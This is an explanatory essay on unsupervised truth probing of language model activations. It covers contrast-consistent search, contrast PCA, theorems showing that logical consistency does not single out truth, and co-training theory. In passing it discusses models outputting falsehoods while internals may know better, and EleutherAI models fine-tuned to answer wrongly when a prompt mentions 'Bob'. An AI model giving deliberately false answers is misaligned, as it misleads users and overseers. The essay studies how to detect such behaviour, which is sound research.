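# Do the classical conditions for learning without labels hold for truth in language models?

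## How can a probe look for truth without labels?

Unsupervised truth probing tries to determine whether a statement is true from a language model's internals, without using examples that a person has marked "true" or "false". A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Predicting text well takes a lot of information about the world, and some of it may never appear in what the model writes. The field grew quickly after *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth detector on unlabelled data. The detector got about 71% of yes-no questions right.

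Machine learning already had theorems showing that a learner needs few labels, or none, if the data have a certain structure. Truth probes rely on this kind of structure, but for the most part nobody has checked whether a language model's internal representations have it.

### Why labels are a problem

The ordinary way to build a truth detector is to gather a few thousand statements, ask people to label each one true or false, and fit a classifier to the labels. This works as long as the people are right. But if they share the popular belief that humans use only a tenth of their brains, the classifier that best fits their labels will predict what they would call true, including their errors. Anyone who shares their mistake and uses the classifier to check the model will then see what looks like independent confirmation of it. More labels from the same people won't help, because those labels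 will contain the same mistake.

The same problem arises in training language models. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human text can pick up human misconceptions, and a model trained to write what people rate highly can pick up errors that the raters miss. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, still relies on human demonstrations and preference judgements, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn that the problem may get worse as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable.

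*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) also raises a more conceptual difficulty. A label records what people take to be true, rather than what information the model has. If the labellers are right about a fact the model never learned, their label is still wrong as a record of what the model knows.

Asking a model what is true is a poor check on its training, because the same training on human text and human ratings produced its answers. This is why researchers are interested in what happens inside the model before it answers.

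### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model processes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), which it passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. This vector has 1,024 entries in UnifiedQA and 4,096 in GPT-J, two of the models in the 2022 experiments. We write $\phi(x)$ for the activation at the last token of a text $x$, at some chosen layer.

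A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant. The weights form a vector $\theta$ with as many entries as the activation, so we can picture $\theta$ as a direction in activation space and the score $\theta^T\phi(x)$ as how far along that direction a text lies. With labels, finding a good $\theta$ is routine statistics. Training the probe does not change the model.

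Researchers grade probes by accuracy or by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. For example, a test set with three true statements and two false ones has six true-false pairings. If the true statement scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where one puts the cut-off between "true" and "false", which is useful when there are no labels for choosing it.

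To get anywhere without labels, the method needs some other source of information about truth. Burns and colleagues get it from contrast pairs. From the question about cats they build two texts:

- $x^+$: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- $x^-$: "Are cats mammals? No"

Exactly one of these is true, and a person can be sure of that without knowing anything about cats. The same method works for any two answers that exclude each other, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. Somebody still has to make sure that the question has a definite answer and that the two options can't both be right, but that takes far less knowledge than answering the question.

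### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

The two halves of a contrast pair differ in two systematic ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The ending is usually by far the bigger difference, so a naive method would find a detector for the word "Yes". CCS therefore starts by subtracting from each activation the mean of its own half:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

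Here $\mu^+$ is the average activation over all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ the average over all the "No" texts. After the subtraction both halves are centred on zero, and the two endings no longer form separate clusters. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they report that this matters less.)

A toy model makes it clearer what this step assumes. Suppose an activation is a sum of a part for the question, $q_i$, a part for the ending, $e$, and a part for truth, $t$:

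$$\phi(x_i^+) = q_i + e + s_i t, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = q_i - e - s_i t$$

with $s_i = 1$ if "Yes" is the right answer and $s_i = -1$ if "No" is. Write $\bar s$ for the average of the $s_i$. After mean subtraction the difference between the two halves is $2(s_i - \bar s)\,t$. The ending has dropped out, as intended. If half the questions have the answer "Yes", then $\bar s = 0$ and the differences are $+2t$ and $-2t$, which is ideal. If nine in ten do, the differences are $0.4t$ and $-3.6t$. And if all of them do, every difference is zero, because the subtraction has thrown out truth along with the ending.

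So the step works best when the labels are balanced, but someone without labels can't check that they are. Canavan and colleagues varied the balance on grade-school maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS did markedly worse than on a balanced set, as the toy model predicts. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well or better, which they call surprising. The toy model does not predict this, evidently because real activations don't add up as neatly as it assumes.

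Next comes the probe itself,

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T \tilde\phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The intended reading of $p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is true. A computer then adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\right]^2$$

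$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-)\,\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is zero. If a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" 0.2, the consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total loss is 0.05.

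A useless probe can minimise either loss alone. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent, and one that gives 0 to everything, calling every statement false, has no confidence loss. Neither probe has zero loss when the two are added. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) calculates that a probe giving the same value $k$ to every text has a combined loss of $(2k-1)^2 + k^2$, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at $k = 0.4$. Confident, opposite answers bring the combined loss towards zero. The minimum is at 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the confidence loss favours values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by also including $1 - p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ in the minimum.

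In practice, the confidence loss contributes much more to accuracy than the consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss at a time, using five datasets on which full CCS reaches between 87% and 100% accuracy. With only the repaired confidence loss, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency loss, it fell to between 60% and 70%. Their probe has no constant $b$, which probably helps the confidence loss, since scores that average to zero can't all be strongly negative.

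The all-0.5 solution does not fully explain why the consistency loss failed. Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution by fixing the length of $\theta$ and removing directions in which the data don't vary at all, but accuracy did not recover. They attribute this to the many directions along which activations barely vary. Every text scores close to 0.5 there, so a probe can be consistent without distinguishing true texts from false ones. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions with high variance, and in these datasets truth lies along one of them. This is a bit awkward for the original motivation of CCS, because the probe finds truth mostly through the confidence loss, which was added as a safeguard, rather than through the consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation.

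After training, the probe answers a question by averaging its two opinions:

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\right]$$

For the cat question with 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.85, which is above the cut-off of 0.5. The losses don't determine whether a value above 0.5 means "yes" or "no". The optimisation starts from random weights and can get stuck, so Burns and colleagues run it ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels.

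Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that the averaging simplifies. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x_i^+) > p(x_i^-)$, and because the sigmoid always increases, that happens exactly when

$$\theta^T\left(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\right) > 0$$

The constant $b$ cancels, along with everything else the two halves have in common. CCS only needs the true half of each pair to lie further along $\theta$ than the false half, even if no single boundary separates all true statements from all false ones.

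Fry and colleagues also advise against reading CCS's outputs as probabilities. They applied CCS to two parts of UnifiedQA on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-no questions about short passages. The outputs looked much more confident for the encoder, which processes the input, than for the decoder, which produces the answer, but accuracy was 52.3% for the encoder and 97.8% for the decoder.

### Contrast PCA

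If only the differences within pairs matter, a probe can work with them directly, as contrast PCA does. It takes the difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for every pair and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Pairs whose differences fall on opposite sides of zero along that direction get opposite answers. In the toy model with balanced labels, the differences are all $+2t$ or $-2t$, so the direction of greatest variance is exactly $t$.

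This procedure uses neither probability nor negation, except in how the pairs were built. Both methods are still in use. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists PCA on paired differences as one of two prominent ways to extract a concept from a model. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model output, includes CCS among its detectors.

### What the first experiments found

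Burns and colleagues tested six models, all small by the standards of 2026, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, naming the topic of a news item, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and picking the sensible ending to a story. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with balanced labels and about nine wordings of the prompt, and split them 60% for training and 40% for testing. People can answer all of these questions, so the experiments don't directly test the method on questions people can't answer, which are the motivation for it.

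The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model and taking whichever answer it gives the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so the researchers calibrated this baseline, shifting its cut-off until half the predictions fell on each side. Here are the accuracies, in percent, with a supervised probe as the ceiling:

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
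|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Contrast PCA | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The sixth model, T0, is missing from the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

CCS beats calibrated zero-shot by four points on average, but almost two-thirds of that advantage comes from T5, and CCS does worse on RoBERTa. A more consistent benefit is that CCS is less sensitive to prompt wording. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, against 6.1 for zero-shot. The supervised probe beats CCS by 12.5 points, so CCS misses information that a linear probe can extract from the activations. Contrast PCA comes within about a point of CCS, which suggests that the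 contrast pairs matter much more than the particular losses.

50% is too low a baseline for these figures. Roger tested untrained probes with random weights, and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. This is partly because the evaluation uses whichever orientation of the probe scores better, so no probe can score below 50%. CCS still did better than the random probes, by about seven points in tests by Fry and colleagues. Averaged over four models and five datasets, random probes scored 63.9%, CCS probes 71.1% and supervised probes 86.7%.

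Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS merely recovers the answer the model would have given anyway. They preceded each question with a series of other questions and absurd answers (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, the square root of banana is 42), because a model that imitates its context would then answer wrongly. This prefix had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

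This result supports the claim that CCS can survive a disturbance of the model's output. Readers have often taken it as a probe finding the truth while the model outputs falsehoods, but a footnote in the paper makes that reading doubtful. A prefix with correct answers had a qualitatively similar effect, so the drop may come from the prefix being unlike the model's training data, with imitation of false answers playing little part. The result also depended on where the researchers took the activations. CCS held up on UnifiedQA's encoder, but on its decoder, which is closer to the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the zero-shot answers did. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie, and they list this among the limitations.

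Better evidence on the same point comes from DeBERTa, a model that learns by filling in blanks. The researchers gave it product reviews with no blanks to fill and with the candidate answer in the middle of the text, so its output at the last token was unlikely to be informative. CCS scored 93.7% on these reviews, against 71.6% for the model's own output. The researchers also found that a probe trained on one dataset often works on others. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly above the figure for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. So CCS finds something that different tasks share, but it is much less clear whether that should be called "truth".

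### Four conditions from classical theory

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency that CCS looks for. Farquhar and colleagues have since proved that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS losses perfectly. If probes trained without labels still find truth, the activations must have some further structure that leads the probes to it. Classical theory offers four candidates for this structure.

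Conditional independence requires two views of each example, either of which is enough to predict the label. Once the label is known, one view must give no further information about the other. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) gives the standard example, in which web pages are sorted using the words on the page as one view and the words in links pointing to it as the other. In a language model, a single network computes everything from the same training text, so it is unclear whether the model contains two sources of information about a statement's truth whose mistakes are unrelated.

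Low-density separation requires the boundary between classes to run through a region with few examples. For truth, this means a gap in activation space between true and false statements. Even if such a gap exists, it may be no wider than the gaps between topics or between cheerful and gloomy texts.

Invariance requires the prediction to stay the same under changes that do not affect the label. A truth probe should classify a statement and its paraphrase the same way, and should change its classification when a "not" reverses the statement's meaning. But a probe that detects popular opinion might also pass this test, because rewording a statement doesn't change whether most people believe it.

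An anchor is any fact or constraint that determines which of the two discovered groups is the true one. Contrast pairs can't provide an anchor, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves every pair as consistent as before. How little outside information would be enough, and could it come from logic alone?

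## Does logical consistency single out truth?

The case for CCS rests on a claim by Burns and colleagues that truth has consistency properties which few other features in a language model are likely to share. But the two CCS losses compare only the two halves of a contrast pair, not one question with another. So a probe could choose its answer to each question by coin toss, give the opposite answer to the other half of the pair, and have zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues formalized this in two theorems.

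### Any yes-no property has perfect loss

**Theorem 1.** Let $h$ be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Then the probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ has the lowest possible CCS loss, and its answer to each question is $h(q_i)$.

The proof consists of putting the probe into the losses:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\,\right]^2 = 0$$

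$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,h(q_i),\; 1 - h(q_i)\,\}^2 = 0$$

The second line holds because one of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - h(q_i)$ is always zero. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac12[h(q_i) + (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))] = h(q_i)$, as the theorem requires.

Take three questions: "Are cats mammals?", "Is 22+59=237?" and "Do humans use only a tenth of their brains?" There are eight ways to answer them, and for each one it is easy to think of a property that produces it:

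| Cats | Sum | Brains | A property with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | The true answer is yes |
| yes | no | yes | Many people would say yes |
| no | yes | yes | The true answer is no |
| no | yes | no | The question contains a digit |
| yes | yes | no | The question has fewer than six words |
| no | no | yes | The question mentions humans |
| yes | yes | yes | The text is a question |
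| no | no | no | The question mentions France |

All eight have a loss of exactly zero. Popular belief does as well as truth, and so does getting everything wrong.

A real probe never reaches zero loss, because the sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem shows that truth does not have the lowest loss among these imperfect probes under the symmetrised loss, in which the confidence term is $\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1-p(x_i^+),\, 1-p(x_i^-)\}^2$.

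**Theorem 2.** Take any probe $p$ and any target classifier $g$. On each question where the probe's answer differs from $g$'s, replace each of the probe's two outputs with one minus its value. The new probe has the same loss as $p$ and gives the same answers as $g$.

On any question where the outputs change, the consistency loss goes from $[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1]^2$ to $[1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)]^2$, which is the same number. The confidence loss is also unchanged, because it is the minimum of four values and the replacement only swaps them. But the averaged prediction goes from $\tilde p$ to $1 - \tilde p$, so the answer flips unless $\tilde p$ is exactly 0.5.

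For example, the probe from the previous section gave the cat question 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", so its symmetrised loss is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. After the replacement, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.8 and the probe's answer is that cats are not mammals, but the loss is still 0.02. With the original loss of the 2022 paper, the correct probe has a loss of 0.05 and the wrong one 0.02, because that loss is biased towards low probabilities. The theorem therefore needs the symmetrised version.

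So a low CCS loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth, because for every other way of answering the questions, some probe has the same loss as the trained one.

### Can a linear probe express every pattern?

These theorems allow any function as a probe, while CCS uses a linear one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They prove that the arbitrary probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

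On the training questions, though, linearity is a weak restriction. A CCS probe's answer depends only on the sign of the score $\theta^T\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two mean-subtracted activations of pair $i$. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions per dataset, with activations of 1,024 or 4,096 entries. Choosing a score for every question therefore gives about 600 linear equations in 1,024 or 4,096 unknowns, which normally have a solution whatever the chosen scores are.

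Mean subtraction makes the differences sum to zero, which adds one condition on the scores. They must also sum to zero, so they can't all be positive or all negative. This excludes "yes to everything" and "no to everything", which leaves six of the eight patterns in the table and all but two of the $2^{600}$ patterns for a full training set.

Getting the loss close to zero takes more dimensions, up to 1,198, because the probe then has to control its output on both halves of each pair. GPT-J has enough dimensions, but UnifiedQA falls slightly short. Burns and colleagues also usually trained on all of the roughly nine wordings together, which makes about 5,400 pairs. The counting argument is weaker in that case, although the pairs still come from the same 600 questions.

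There is direct evidence that CCS probes overfit in this way. Roger measured the CCS loss on questions the probes had not seen in training. It was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that assigns every answer a probability of 0.4. These probes were often confident that "Yes" and "No" were both true, or both false. They still had high accuracy, because they were usually more confident about whichever of the two judgments was correct. This is quite damaging to the original motivation for CCS, because a probe can classify new questions well without being consistent on them, as it was trained to be.

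The need to generalise does limit which patterns the probe can use. A pattern made by tossing coins fits the training questions but predicts nothing about a new one. To work on new questions, the probe's direction has to follow something that the model computes for every question, which rules out nearly all of the $2^{600}$ patterns. The patterns that remain are the ones to worry about, because it is useful for a language model to compute things like what people believe or whether a text is cheerful.

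The solution the probe reaches, among those that survive, depends on inductive bias, which is everything besides the loss that makes some solutions easier to reach than others. Farquhar and colleagues list the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model as sources of it. Variance also matters, because the confidence loss pulls probes towards high-variance directions. Schouten and Bloem measured this pull on film reviews. Probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one). Probes trained with only the consistency loss had almost no component along the highest-variance directions.

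Another result points the same way. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes does well after training on a single contrast pair, though this varied a lot between datasets. One pair only says that its two halves should get opposite answers, which almost any direction can satisfy. If that is enough to find truth, then truth must already be very easy to find in the activations. (For this test they used the prompt wording with the best zero-shot accuracy, and it takes labels to know which one that is.)

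### Contrast PCA already rewards consistency

Contrast PCA does nearly as well as CCS without using the CCS losses, which makes sense if those losses matter so little. But EleutherAI, a research group that tried to improve on CCS, showed with a short calculation that the two methods are more similar than they look.

Let $A = \theta^T\tilde\phi(x^+)$ and $B = \theta^T\tilde\phi(x^-)$ be the scores of the two halves along some direction $\theta$ of length one. Contrast PCA picks the direction that maximises the variance of $A - B$. Both scores average to zero after mean subtraction, so

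$$\text{Var}(A - B) = E[(A-B)^2] = E[A^2] + E[B^2] - 2E[AB]$$

$$= \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The two variances are large when scores lie far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The covariance term increases the total when one half scores high and the other low, which is a form of consistency.

The link to CCS can be made tighter. Without the constant $b$, the CCS consistency loss is zero exactly when $A + B = 0$. Expanding $\text{Var}(A+B)$ in the same way and adding the two results gives

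$$\text{Var}(A - B) = 2\left[\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)\right] - \text{Var}(A + B)$$

So contrast PCA maximises confidence minus a penalty for inconsistency, much as CCS does.

Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons (2023) that contrast PCA and a related clustering method reach 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS. Emmons used an earlier version of the 2022 results. With the current averages, the figure for contrast PCA is 98.5%. This slightly overstates how close contrast PCA comes to CCS, since guessing would already reach 70% of CCS's accuracy. If we count only accuracy above 50%, the figure is about 95%. Emmons's conclusion that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's accuracy still seems right.

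Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether CCS and contrast PCA give the same answers. Two methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$ and unrelated errors would agree on a share $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the questions, which is 58% if both are 70% accurate. In every combination of model and dataset they tried, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. With the accuracies fixed, this can only happen if both methods are wrong on the same questions more often. I would not read too much into it, though, because some questions are hard for every method, and that alone produces shared errors.

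### When the consistency term helps

The direction that maximizes one part of the variance identity may not maximize the other. Suppose that along the truth direction the halves score $+2$ and $-2$, or the reverse. Then $\text{Var}(A-B) = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16$. Along some other direction, the "Yes" half scores $+6$ or $-6$ and the "No" half always scores 0. This direction isn't consistent at all, but its variance is $36 + 0 + 0 = 36$, so contrast PCA picks it over the truth direction.

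Something like this happens in practice. Schouten and Bloem usually took activations from Llama-2-7b at the answer word, where contrast PCA does about as well as CCS on the easier datasets. They also took them one token later, at the full stop, and there contrast PCA failed on three datasets. They then tried a variant that drops $\text{Var}(A)$ and $\text{Var}(B)$ and keeps only the covariance term. These are the accuracies at the full stop, in percent, with the median of 30 runs for CCS:

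| Dataset | Contrast PCA | CCS | Covariance term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | 92 | 93 |
| Cities and their countries | 51 | 98 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 93 | 93 |

The differences still contained truth, but it ranked second by variance on two datasets and fourth on the other. The covariance term was enough to find it. This is the best evidence that negation consistency makes its own contribution, and it qualifies the earlier result that the CCS consistency loss does poorly alone. Directions with almost no variation can satisfy that loss, whereas a strongly negative covariance requires both halves to vary.

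EleutherAI's experiments had the opposite result. The models were fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". The probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's harder ones. Averaged over all layers, the negation-consistency term made probes worse, and the variance term, which the researchers had suspected was useless, was important. The best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, against 0.611 for contrast PCA. EleutherAI describes all the effects as small, and the contrast pairs were unlike the fine-tuning text, so I would put more weight on the full-stop result. But that result comes from testing probes on the same kind of data they were trained on, so it doesn't show that consistency helps a probe transfer to a setting where the model answers falsely, which is what the method is for.

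### Many probes pass

Roger's experiments show that the loss does little to single out truth. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reaches at least 90% accuracy.

A small model explains how his random probes could average 75% on some of these. Suppose the difference for each pair is $+u$ or $-u$, depending on the right answer, plus noise spread evenly over many directions. A random direction picks up some of both. If $r$ is the total variance due to truth divided by the total variance due to noise, then the average accuracy of random probes, using the better orientation of each, is

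$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{r}$$

This equals 75% when $r = 1$, so random probes in this model reach 75% when truth accounts for half of all the variance in the differences. Real noise isn't spread evenly, but truth is probably still so salient on such datasets that almost any method will find it, so a particular method's success is little evidence of why it works.

Roger then trained CCS repeatedly, forcing each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, accuracy was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second, and it fell only slightly over 20 rounds. At first sight, this means that the model has at least 20 different truth-like features and CCS cannot choose between them.

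The 20 directions could also all reflect a single feature. If true and false examples form two well-separated clusters, many different boundaries will separate them. Twenty mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22, with the line joining the clusters, which is enough for each direction to separate them if they are far enough apart.

A further result from Roger supports this reading, but less than it seems to. When he removed the single direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Artificial data with two separate features, each of which predicts the label, can produce the same drop, because linear classifiers generally do badly once the two classes have the same average. A better test would be whether the 20 probes give different answers to the same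 new questions, since the number of probes hardly matters if their answers agree.

### What negation consistency rules out

Consistency does exclude something. In the toy model from the previous section, the part of the activation that describes the question, $q_i$, is the same in both halves and drops out of the difference. The same goes for topic, length and language, so a linear probe normally can't answer "yes" just because a question contains a digit. Although that property has perfect loss in Theorem 1, the model would have to represent it with opposite signs in the two halves, and there is usually no reason for it to do so. (This filter leaks: a later section describes probes that picked up random words added to the text.)

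Any property of the question and proposed answer together satisfies logical consistency if it reverses when the answer does. Truth is one such property, and so is "this is what most people would say". Another turned up by accident in COPA, a dataset of everyday cause and effect and one of the ten in the original CCS experiments. An item might state that a host served dinner to his guests and ask which effect is more likely, that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. One option is more sensible, but often one is also nastier, and that difference reverses just as reliably when the answer does.

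Schouten and Bloem found that the most contrast-consistent direction on COPA tracks how unpleasant the chosen option is. The second most consistent direction predicts the sensible answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of their 30 CCS runs. Both directions stood out clearly from the rest, so they could tell from the data that the pairs contained more than one contrast, but they had to read the examples and check the labels to identify the contrasts.

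## Are there independent views of a statement's truth?

Consistency can't distinguish between the two contrasts in COPA. But according to classical theory, agreement between two conditionally independent views does single out the label.

### The co-training theorem

Blum and Mitchell called their method co-training. We write each example as $x = (x_1, x_2)$, with one part for each view. In their experiment with web pages from computer science departments, $x_1$ was the page's own text and $x_2$ the text of the links to it. The label $y$ was 1 for the home page of a course and 0 for anything else. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

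1. Either view is enough to determine the label, so there are functions with $f_1(x_1) = f_2(x_2) = y$ for every example.
2. The views are conditionally independent: $P(x_1 \mid x_2, y) = P(x_1 \mid y)$, and the same with the views swapped.
3. Some efficient algorithm can learn $f_2$ from examples whose labels contain random errors.
4. There is a "weakly useful" predictor $h(x_1)$ to start from. For some $\epsilon > 0$ it outputs 1 at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, and $P(y=1 \mid h=1) \ge P(y=1) + \epsilon$.

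Given all four, a computer can learn the label to any desired accuracy from unlabelled examples alone.

The proof uses $h$ to label examples for a learner that sees only the second view. Suppose half of all pages are course pages, the word "handouts" appears on 10% of pages, and 80% of the pages with that word are course pages. Used as $h$, the word misses 84% of the course pages and wrongly marks 4% of the others. But by assumption 2, which course pages it misses is independent of the words in their links, so these mistakes act like random noise in the second learner's labels. A learner that tolerates noise can average it out as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.88. Blum and Mitchell show that the sum is below 1 for every weakly useful predictor.

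The experiment started from 12 labelled pages. Two classifiers, one per view, took turns labelling the pages they were most confident about and adding them to a common training set. The error of the combined classifier fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. Labelling every page as not a course page gives an error of 22%. The method needs a starting predictor, and a later section discusses how many labels that takes.

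### Why agreement is enough

The independence assumption does most of the work, and a short calculation shows how.

**Proposition.** Let the views $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent given the label, and let $g_1(x_1)$ and $g_2(x_2)$ be classifiers that output 0 or 1. If the classifiers always agree, then both are constant, both equal the label, or both equal its opposite.

To prove it, take the examples of one class. Let $a$ be the probability that $g_1$ outputs 1 on them, and $b$ the same probability for $g_2$. By independence, the classifiers disagree with probability

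$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b$$

If this is zero, both products are zero, so either $a = b = 0$ or $a = b = 1$. Within each class, then, both classifiers always give the same answer. With two classes, that allows four classifiers: one that always outputs 0, one that always outputs 1, one that outputs the label, and one that outputs its opposite.

The result still holds approximately when the classifiers disagree slightly. The expression above is at least the smaller of $a$ and $1-a$, so if the classifiers disagree on 5% of a class, each gives its usual answer on at least 95% of that class. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves a similar bound for classifiers learned from finite samples, which justifies training two classifiers simply to agree.

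CCS had $2^{600}$ patterns to choose from, nearly all of them useless. Two independent views would leave only four, two of which are constant and easy to spot. Blum and Mitchell list the same four possibilities in a footnote and remark that such a strong theorem makes the independence assumption look less plausible.

### The halves of a contrast pair are one view

It is tempting to treat the "Yes" half and the "No" half as two views, with the answer reversed in one of them. But both come from the same question. In the toy model from the first section, the mean-subtracted halves satisfy

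$$\tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - 2(s_i - \bar s)\,t$$

Once we know the right answer $s_i$, one half determines the other exactly, so the two views are as far from independent as they can be. Blum and Mitchell warn that in the extreme case $x_1 = x_2$, a learner may learn nothing from unlabelled examples.

They also draw the data as a graph, which makes the connection with CCS precise. Each distinct value of the first view is a dot on the left, each distinct value of the second is a dot on the right, and each example is a line joining its two values. Two classifiers that always agree must give the same answer throughout any connected piece of the graph, so a graph with $k$ pieces allows $2^k$ patterns of answers. If the views are conditionally independent, every left-hand value in a class can occur with every right-hand value in that class, so each class is a single piece and there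 are $2^2 = 4$ patterns. With contrast pairs, each question contributes one line that touches no other line. Six hundred questions therefore make 600 pieces and allow all $2^{600}$ patterns, which is the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues in another form.

Contrast pairs show this overlap in real models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, built such pairs by adding "Is this claim true?" and then "Yes" or "No" to a statement. A model that reads from left to right computes identical activations for both texts in a pair at every token before the last. So when the researchers averaged each text's activations over all tokens and subtracted one average from the other, they got the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens.

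### Other candidates inside one model

Paraphrases express the same claim in different words, so a model's mistake about the claim is a shared cause of errors on all of them. If the training text taught the model that humans use only a tenth of their brains, it will probably get "ninety per cent of the brain lies idle" wrong as well. Paraphrases are therefore not independent views of the claim's truth, though they can still be useful as a constraint.

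Different layers are connected even more directly, because the activations at one layer, taken over all tokens, completely determine the activations at the next. Two layers could be independent given truth only if the later one kept nothing from the earlier one except truth, and a layer that has to help predict the next word keeps much more than that. Gorbett and colleagues compared depths, but they measured how often two different models fail together, not whether two layers of the same model fail on the same statements. The rate of shared failures hardly changed with depth (9.9% of false statements at the last layer, 10.1% at three-quarters depth).

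A probe and the model's own output are a better pair, because they sometimes fail on different questions. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now old models. On science exam questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and a supervised probe 88.6%. A weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%, which would be impossible if the probe only corrected the output's errors and made no new ones. On the other two datasets, the average beat the GPT-J probe by 0.2 and 0.3 points. Most disagreements came from one of the two being unsure. Confident contradictions were rare except on one dataset, where the probe also made many errors.

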